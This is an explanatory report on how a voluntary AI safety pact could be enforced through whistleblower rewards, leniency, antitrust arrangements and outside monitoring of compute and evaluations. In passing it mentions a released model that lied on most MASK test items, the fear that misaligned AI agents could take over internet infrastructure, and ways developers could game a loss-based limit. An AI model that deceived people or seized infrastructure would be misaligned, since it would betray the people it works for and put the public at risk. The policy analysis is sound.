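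The cloud company may be the first to confess because it has less at stake in the breach than the developer. Suppose it faces a fine of 60 for the forbidden run, with a 10 per cent chance of detection. Staying silent then has an expected cost of 6, while confessing with immunity costs nothing. But if confessing would also lose it future business worth 50 from the developer, staying silent leaves it 44 better off, and immunity alone is not enough to make it confess.

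This design works only if the cloud company is legally responsible for its part in a breach. A supplier with no duty under the pact has no need for immunity, so the authority would have to pay it for information instead. The supplier may also not know about the breach, since it can see how much computing a customer uses without knowing what the computing is for.

Joint offenders might also confess too late. Most of the first leniency applicants that Gärtner and Zhou studied waited until their cartel had collapsed. A confession that late cannot undo the harm if a dangerous model has already escaped or spread.

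The remaining option is to pay individuals, who often know about a breach even when only one company is guilty. The table shows what each design needs.

| Design | Penalty | Authority | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency for a developer that reports itself | A large fine, reduced after a confession | Can set fines and check that the developer has given up what it gained | The developer must keep to the pact's limits |
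| Leniency for the first joint offender | A separate fine for each offender | Can promise immunity that other authorities will respect | Partners and suppliers must not help with a breach |
| Rewards for individuals | A fine large enough to fund the reward, or a separate fund | Can investigate tips and protect the people who send them | The developer must keep to the limits and must not punish or silence staff who report |

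In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), so there would be no fine to share with an employee who reported a violation.

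Developers could create a penalty by contract, for example by depositing money that they would lose if they broke the pact. Part of the forfeited deposit could pay the whistleblower. However, the contract would make the pact easier to challenge under competition law.

States are even harder to penalise, since no authority can simply fine a government. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) suggests that an international whistleblower programme could still discourage breaches by making discovery more likely. It also proposes that the United States offer special visas to foreign informants. An official who exposes a secret government project may face prison at home, so a safe place to live could matter more than money.

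### Twenty insiders

Suppose a breach is worth 50 to a developer, the fine is 200 and outsiders have a 10 per cent chance of detecting the breach. The expected fine is 20, so the breach yields an expected profit of 30. The developer would stop expecting a profit only if the chance of detection reached 25 per cent.

Now suppose that 20 insiders know about the breach and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that they all stay silent is 0.98²⁰, or 67 per cent. The chance that they all stay silent and outsiders also miss the breach is 0.9 × 0.67, or 60 per cent, so the overall chance of detection is 40 per cent. The expected fine rises to 80, and the developer now expects to lose 30.

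This calculation depends heavily on the insiders deciding independently. But they share an employer, and often an interest in its share price. They may all believe the breach is harmless, or they may all have seen the company dismiss the last person who complained. In the table, each insider's average chance of reporting stays at 2 per cent, but how closely their decisions are linked varies.

| How insiders behave | At least one reports | Overall detection | Developer's expected profit |
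|---|---|---|---|
| Each decides independently | 33% | 40% | −30 |
| In a fifth of companies each has a 10% chance of reporting; in the rest nobody reports | 18% | 26% | −2 |
| In a tenth of companies each has a 20% chance of reporting; in the rest nobody reports | 10% | 19% | 12 |
| All report or none do | 2% | 12% | 26 |

When insiders all behave alike, 20 of them are hardly more likely to expose a breach than one. In the last row, the fine would have to exceed about 420 to deter a breach. A developer that knows its own staff is even more dangerous, because it can wait until it is confident of their loyalty. It can also tell fewer people: with only five independent insiders, the chance of detection falls to 19 per cent and the breach becomes profitable again.

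Rewards could weaken or strengthen the link between insiders' decisions. If only the first person to report receives money, an employee who suspects that a colleague is about to report has a reason to hurry. Without a reward, each of the 20 insiders may leave the unpleasant job of reporting to somebody else.

Adding insiders who work for someone else would also reduce the dependence on loyal staff. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading developer give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check that it kept its safety commitments (Amodei, 2026). In the example, evaluators with an independent 20 per cent chance of noticing a breach would raise the chance of detection to 29 per cent even in the last row, which is just enough to deter the breach.

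Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The example supports this objection. Without the fine of 200, a breach would be profitable however likely the evaluators were to find it, unless exposure drove away enough customers or did enough damage to the developer's reputation.

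Leniency for the developer can also undo much of what the insiders achieve. Suppose that the independent insiders always complain to their managers first, and the developer can then confess, receive immunity and give up its gain. In one case out of three it confesses and ends with nothing, and in the other two it still expects 30. The breach is worth 20 on average, compared with a loss of 30 without leniency. To deter it, the authority would have to fine a confessing developer at least 60. Full immunity makes sense for a cartel member because it tempts the member to betray its partners, but a developer acting alone has no partners.

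### Who reports, and what happens to them?

The 2 per cent in the example is invented, and nobody knows the true figure for AI companies. Beri and Baker looked for evidence in other industries by taking a random sample of 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Beri and Baker gave a range where the sources left a question open.

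At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and about four-fifths of these insiders were executives or mid-level employees. At least 87 per cent seemed to have a moral motive, though many had other motives too. A third bore a grudge, and 27 per cent hoped for financial gain.

Only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them, so the low figure for money does not show that rewards are ineffective. Beri and Baker also cite a review of experiments which found that rewards make people more likely to report. The evidence is mixed on whether payment weakens moral motives. In a separate study, pharmaceutical whistleblowers who could receive 15–25 per cent of the money recovered still named integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons for reporting.

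Between 57 and 67 per cent of the 30 suffered retaliation. Employers unjustly dismissed at least a fifth of them, and four received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of 43 to 57 per cent, though it helped a few. At least 43 per cent had hesitated for fear of retaliation, and at least 40 per cent had doubted that anyone would act on their report.

Famous cases are a poor guide to ordinary ones. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, but anonymous informants are much less likely to become famous. Retaliation may also look more common than it is, because a dismissed or threatened employee makes a better news story. Every case involved someone who reported successfully, so Beri and Baker could not directly compare these people with a similar group who stayed silent. They tried to compensate by noting what was known about colleagues who did not report. The sample still cannot show what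 share of insiders report wrongdoing, the most important number for the example.

The study is more useful on timing. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Half of first reports went to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83 per cent of final reports went outside. Continuing wrongdoing with a known end date typically lasted about three years. In AI, a report that took a year might come too late. Amodei worried in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned AI agents could take over much of the internet's machinery.

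Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a larger share of the penalty than the 10–30 per cent that the SEC pays people who report securities offences. An employee of a leading developer may give up a very well-paid career in an industry where many people know one another. Someone who stood to lose $20 million would need a fine of about $67 million to break even at 30 per cent, and more if the authority might not win the case. Beri and Baker would keep the reward below the fine, because otherwise the company and the informant could stage an offence and share the profit.

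Large rewards will also attract bad tips. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people. False tips mostly waste the authority's time, but if it acts on them they also weaken deterrence, because developers that keep the pact may be fined too. In the example, a developer that breaches the pact has a 40 per cent chance of a fine. If honest developers had a 20 per cent chance of a mistaken fine, keeping the pact would save a developer only 40 in expected fines, less than the 50 it could gain from a breach.

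### The law for AI staff, and rewards for reporting smuggled chips

Employees of AI companies have some protection when they report dangers, but they can seldom expect a reward. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It forbids leading developers to retaliate against employees who assess or manage serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report problems internally.

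The act could apply to a private pact only indirectly. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and California can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. If a developer wrote the pact's limits into its framework, a breach would also violate the act, and the developer's safety staff could report it with legal protection. But a fine of $1 million would hardly deter a company that spends billions on AI, and even a reward of 30 per cent of the fine would come to only $300,000.

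The EU's AI Act extends existing EU whistleblower protections to people who report violations of the act. In the US Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025 to protect AI staff. Both measures are meant to shield people from retaliation, not to pay them for reporting.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions. Beri and Baker suggest that a whistleblower programme could bring cases to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the restrictions. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would pay informants 10–30 per cent of the resulting fines.

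Rewards for reporting are better suited to exposing chip smuggling than breaches of a voluntary safety pact. Export controls already impose a legal duty, and the agency can fine violators. A smuggled shipment may also pass through a reseller, a freight company and a buyer in different countries. If several of them know that it is illegal, offering immunity to the first to confess could make each hurry to report before the others. A report of smuggled chips might also reveal that a developer or state had broken a promise to limit its computing power.

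### Is a safety pact itself a cartel?

Developers that agree to slow down may be breaking competition law. US courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds, including price fixing and agreements to restrict output, as illegal *per se*, so the parties cannot defend them by showing that they had good reasons.

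*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a promise by competitors to stop developing and selling new models looks much like an agreement to restrict output. It examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a safety test, and other developers then pause work on similar models. The legal risk depends on the scheme's design. It is lowest if each developer decides for itself, because there is then no agreement to challenge, and highest if developers formally promise to pause. The risk falls in between if each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, because one company's failed test would still hold back its rivals' products.

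Felstead points out that the features that make a pause reliable also help prove that an agreement exists. A pact that rewards whistleblowers needs a definite limit, a way to check it and a penalty for breaking it. If the pact is illegal, each of these is evidence against its members, and an employee who reports a breach may also reveal the pact's terms. A developer that regretted joining a secret pact might report the pact itself and ask for antitrust immunity.

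Amodei acknowledged the problem in September 2026, writing that coordination among developers in democratic countries would sometimes be "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), he said the government did not need to take part but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

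The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported his proposals the same day, 12 September. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption" to begin. The next day, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

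On 18 September four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the four companies in a federal court in California, in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*. They argue that an agreement to improve AI more slowly makes their subscriptions less valuable. They seek triple damages for a nationwide class of subscribers and an order to stop the alleged agreement. They do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on their claim.

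Unlike the secret cartels that leniency exposes, this alleged agreement was, according to the complaint, "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, and argue that his request for a waiver shows the companies knew the legal risk.

The public statements are weak evidence of an agreement, because executives can all say that slower progress would be wise without promising one another to slow down. Lehane's remark helps the plaintiffs more because it shows direct contact between competitors, though the companies could have been discussing safety tests rather than the speed of development. The Third Circuit's casino ruling, described earlier, shows that a case built on indirect evidence can survive an early request to dismiss it. But it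 does not bind the California court, and the plaintiffs would still have to prove an agreement.

If the developers had made a definite pact, a court might reject their safety argument. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act, which rests on the assumption that competition is beneficial. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought their products. But a company's lawyers may still advise against a pact that could bring years of litigation, even if they expect to win.

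Others doubt that developers need or deserve special treatment. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves them more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that want both regulation and exemptions. The Trump administration dismissed their bid as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics of an exemption suspect that leading companies would use a slowdown to protect themselves from competitors.

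Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the competition agencies. One recalled that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. Another warned that if agencies accepted safety as an excuse for less competition, other industries would ask them to accept other social goals. At least one thought any explicit coordination would need an exemption or guidance. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not name the experts, and their answers do not measure opinion across the profession.

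A group of developers could seek guidance by submitting a detailed plan to the Department of Justice and asking for a business review letter, in which the department states how it views the proposed conduct. The department and the FTC could also replace the general guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. They have since opened a public inquiry into the subject. Neither a letter nor new guidelines would necessarily stop customers or state governments from suing.

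Congress could give firmer protection. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests amending a law that already limits antitrust damages for joint research and guarantees that courts judge it under the rule of reason. That law excludes agreements to restrict output, so he would add a narrow, temporary exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger. Congress could also copy the antitrust exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. This would protect developers that warn one another about dangerous behaviour in their models, but it would not clearly allow them to agree on a pause.

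The simplest legal solution is for Congress to set the limits, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. The law could also provide the fines, investigating authority and employee protection that a reward programme needs. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines legislation that would require audits and embedded evaluators and limit the speed of AI development. A US law would not bind developers in China, and Amodei also wants an international agreement, which would again depend on finding breaches in countries that may hide them.

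## Could public data expose a breach of an AI safety pact?

People outside an AI developer can see some of what it builds, buys and publishes, though they cannot watch its training runs. The table lists these traces, each with a promise it could help to check.

| Trace | Promise it could check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and permits | A cap on computing power | Small sites, and who uses the chips |
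| Electricity supply | The same cap | Whether the chips train models or serve customers |
| Chip purchases and spending | The same cap | A forbidden run that costs little |
| Job adverts | A promise to put more staff on safety | Transfers within the company |
| Published safety documents | A duty to test models | Models the company never announces |
| Release dates and benchmark scores | A pause in training | Models used only inside the company |

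### Measuring data centres from above

The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centres. It finds them through news reports and by searching satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group counts the cooling units and their fans to estimate how much power the chips inside can use, and from that how many chips there are. At a Google building in Omaha, the group counted seven cooling towers and estimated their capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit.

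Most estimates are less precise. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. It thinks 80 per cent of its chip power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site it puts at 100 MW probably has between 71 and 140. Some errors have been much larger. Epoch AI first estimated a building at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin at 1,500 MW because it had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another.

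Trackers also disagree with one another. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI expects Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, to be the first to reach 1,000 MW, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth. Outsiders can't easily settle such a dispute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that SemiAnalysis sells its model instead of publishing it, and that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to read satellite images.

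On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. The database may miss data centres below 100 MW, and Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Even when Epoch measures a site well, it may not know which developer is renting the chips.

Suppose a pact limited each developer to 1,000 MW, and a tracker knew exactly which sites each one used. If Epoch AI's errors follow a bell curve (in percentage terms), an authority would have to ignore estimates below about 1,540 MW to have only a 5 per cent chance of wrongly accusing a developer with exactly 1,000 MW. A developer that really had 1,540 MW would then have an even chance of escaping detection. If a developer had several sites, the errors might partly cancel out, making the total more accurate.

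Satellite images would work better for checking a promise not to build. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites take up to two years to go from empty land to operating, which would give the other parties time to object. Images have already shown Microsoft pausing work on the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025. Epoch AI has also studied a Huawei data centre in China, so this method doesn't require the developer's consent.

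### A training run small enough to hide

A pact might instead limit the size of a single training run. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, says this surprised people who had assumed the runs were much larger.

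A small data centre can carry out 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. If a run achieves 40 per cent of that speed, around 16,000 of these chips could finish it in three months. At 700 watts per chip, plus 74 per cent for other equipment, they would need about 20 MW. Epoch AI could easily miss a separate site of that size. Alternatively, the run could use about a fifth of one building in Abilene, where nobody outside could distinguish it from other work.

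Financial data would not reveal it either. At $2 an hour for each chip, the run would cost about $70 million. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The run would cost less than 1 per cent of that.

Electricity data have a similar weakness. Grid operators announce large new connections, and drones with thermal cameras can show that a data centre is running. But chips also use power when they run models for customers, so a developer could switch some of them to a forbidden training run without changing total power use much.

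In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous commenter called McCandlish's figure bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. One such proposal, Plan A, assumed that inspectors could watch every group of chips large enough to train a dangerous model. Another commenter replied that McCandlish had said "most" models, and that the most powerful ones had probably used more. Even so, a limit high enough for outsiders to check would have allowed most of Anthropic's models that year, including some that were the most capable of their time.

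### Comparing promises with conduct

Outsiders have had more success checking written safety commitments. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' safety policies, compared several of those policies with what the companies did. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the results.

In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent. The company replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

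OpenAI's safety framework seemed to require safeguards against misaligned behaviour for any model with high cybersecurity capability. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it had put in that class, and admitted in its safety report that its safeguards might not appear to meet the requirement. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. Two outside critics examined the wording and found no ambiguity.

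The Google case most resembles a cartel screen, because a benchmark score raised the suspicion. On 12 February 2026 Google updated the Deep Think mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new safety evaluations after any material increase in performance. A spokesperson said that Deep Think still ran on the older model and was covered by that model's evaluations, and later added that Google had carried out more tests. A week after the update Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested that Deep Think had already been using a new model. That inference is reasonable, but Google did not confirm it.

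The Midas Project looks for violations, so its interpretations deserve some caution, but it relied mostly on the companies' own documents and published scores. In the xAI and OpenAI cases, the parties agreed on the facts but disagreed about what the rule meant. A pact could avoid some of these disputes by defining its terms precisely and naming someone to interpret them.

A developer can also change the rule. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Anyone could see the change by comparing the two versions of its policy, but Anthropic could no longer breach the promise once it had dropped it. Parties to a pact would need to prevent one another from withdrawing in this way.

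### Models that nobody outside can test

Release dates and benchmark scores cover only what a developer has chosen to release. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) charts Anthropic's progress and includes three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that Anthropic had not released. The November model was considerably more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. A developer could therefore break a pact that limited capabilities months before a public benchmark showed it.

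Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had published similar data in November. Both used pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to go below certain loss levels until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from OpenAI's figures that pretraining loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since February, about seven times as fast. They could calculate this only after OpenAI published the data. Outsiders could not repeat the test, because OpenAI had measured the loss on text from its private code.

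A limit on pretraining loss would be hard to enforce even if every developer reported its loss. Kaplan points out that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so a developer could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could manipulate the measure, for example by building a very capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was.

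### Could anyone confirm Anthropic's delay?

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company had also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety projects. Both that article and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) attribute the news to Amodei, and neither gives independent evidence that the run had not started.

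A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining some models and be using the time to develop them further. Several possibilities, including this one, would look much the same from outside.

| What Anthropic might be doing | What a satellite would show | What would settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
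| Delaying the run as announced | Data centres in use | Records of the jobs on its chips |
| Running it on chips rented elsewhere | Data centres in use | Rental contracts and bills |
| Calling it research, or an update to an older model | Data centres in use | The size of the run and the model it started from |
| Developing models it has already pretrained | Data centres in use | The dates of earlier runs |

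The November model in Kaplan's charts makes the last possibility more plausible, but Amodei's account could still be true. Anthropic could have finished pretraining that model and then delayed the next one, as he said. The delay would be real, but it would have hurt the company less because there was other work to do.

A sincere delay might also have too small an effect for outsiders to notice. In Lifland's model (2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), postponing the run for six weeks while other research continued delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thought this was a slight underestimate.

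Even a complete stop in Anthropic's growth would be hard to measure over only six weeks. If its computing power normally grows fourfold a year, as its spending does, the stop would leave it 15 per cent below where it would otherwise have been, a much smaller difference than the usual error in Epoch AI's estimates. Outsiders also don't know when Anthropic would otherwise have released its next model, so a late release would prove nothing.

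There are still reasons to believe Amodei. Many employees would know if the announcement was false, and another commenter on the same post expected one of them to expose it. But this argument depends on insiders, and public data add very little to it. The same is true of an earlier pause at OpenAI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman's statement that a security breach had forced the company to stop training its own models.

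Anthropic has argued that a coordinated pause would need a credible way for developers to show they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

### Too few developers and no known breaches

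Cartel screens work best with many similar observations and some proven cases. Huber and Imhof trained their programs on hundreds of Swiss tenders and knew that cartels had rigged most of them. A safety pact might have five members, and nobody has a record of proven breaches to train a screen on.

Suppose an authority tests five developers every month for signs of a breach, and each test wrongly flags an honest developer 5 per cent of the time. Those 60 tests a year will produce about three false alarms. If one breach occurs every five years and the test catches it half the time, the authority will get one true alarm and about 30 false ones in ten years, so only about 3 per cent of its alarms will be true. Most alarms are false because breaches are rare, which is also why most flags in ordinary tenders are false.

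The authority would do better if breaches lasted longer. Suppose each breach lasts six months and every monthly test has a 50 per cent chance of detecting it. Five years would bring an average of three true alarms and about 15 false ones, so 17 per cent of the alarms would be true. If the authority waited for two alarms in a row, it would catch two-thirds of breaches, and about half of these double alarms would be true.

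As with repeated flags in tenders, this works only if false alarms are independent. A tracker that misidentified the cooling equipment at a site like Fairwater would repeat the error every month until someone noticed.

The authority could not be sure of its error rates either. If 60 tests of five honest developers over a year produced three false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 14 per cent, even if the tests were independent. The authority could not measure how often the test catches a breach until somebody proved one by other means. By then the developers might be using different chips and training methods.

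Developers are also harder to compare than bidders. Road builders bidding for the same contract submit prices for the same work on the same day, so a screen can compare those prices directly. One AI developer may own its data centres while another rents them from several companies. A developer's computing power may also increase suddenly because it has won more customers, so growing faster than its rivals is poor evidence of a breach.

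However, three false alarms a year are few enough to investigate individually. A screen of 10,000 tenders may produce more than a thousand false alarms, which is too many. An authority that monitored five developers could send an inspector after every alarm if the pact allowed it. Without inspections, a false alarm could damage the pact by convincing honest developers that a rival had broken it.

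### What embedded evaluators could add

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations each work within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

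Evaluators with this kind of access could check things that satellite images don't show. To check Anthropic's delay, they could look at which jobs its chips had run since November and ask the engineers who would have started the new model. They might also recognise a relabelled run from its size and output. For their analysis of OpenAI's loss, published through METR, Cotra and Denain had only the figures that OpenAI released and had to discuss what further data would help.

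But the agreed scope of an assessment may leave out the records that matter for a pact. OpenAI's assessors could study a model's behaviour thoroughly without seeing the company's training schedule. A developer planning a breach could also hide the project from its evaluators or rent chips through another company. Evaluators would be more likely to notice a breach if they could speak to staff freely and inspect bills as well as models.

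Evaluators also work only where a developer lets them in. Public data are much less detailed, but they cover developers that refuse access and can reveal a false declaration. If a developer declared three data centres and satellite images showed a fourth, the other parties could demand an explanation. Evaluators could then find out what the chips there were doing.

The same division of work would matter in an agreement between states. Beri and Baker note that a country could gain by secretly breaking a pact while its rivals kept to it, unless it faced a high enough risk of discovery, and they cite research on such agreements by Baker and colleagues (2025) and Harack (2025). Whistleblowers could help where evaluators and satellites could not detect enough.

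Many people in the industry think there is not yet a way to check such an agreement. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to deliberately control the speed of AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.
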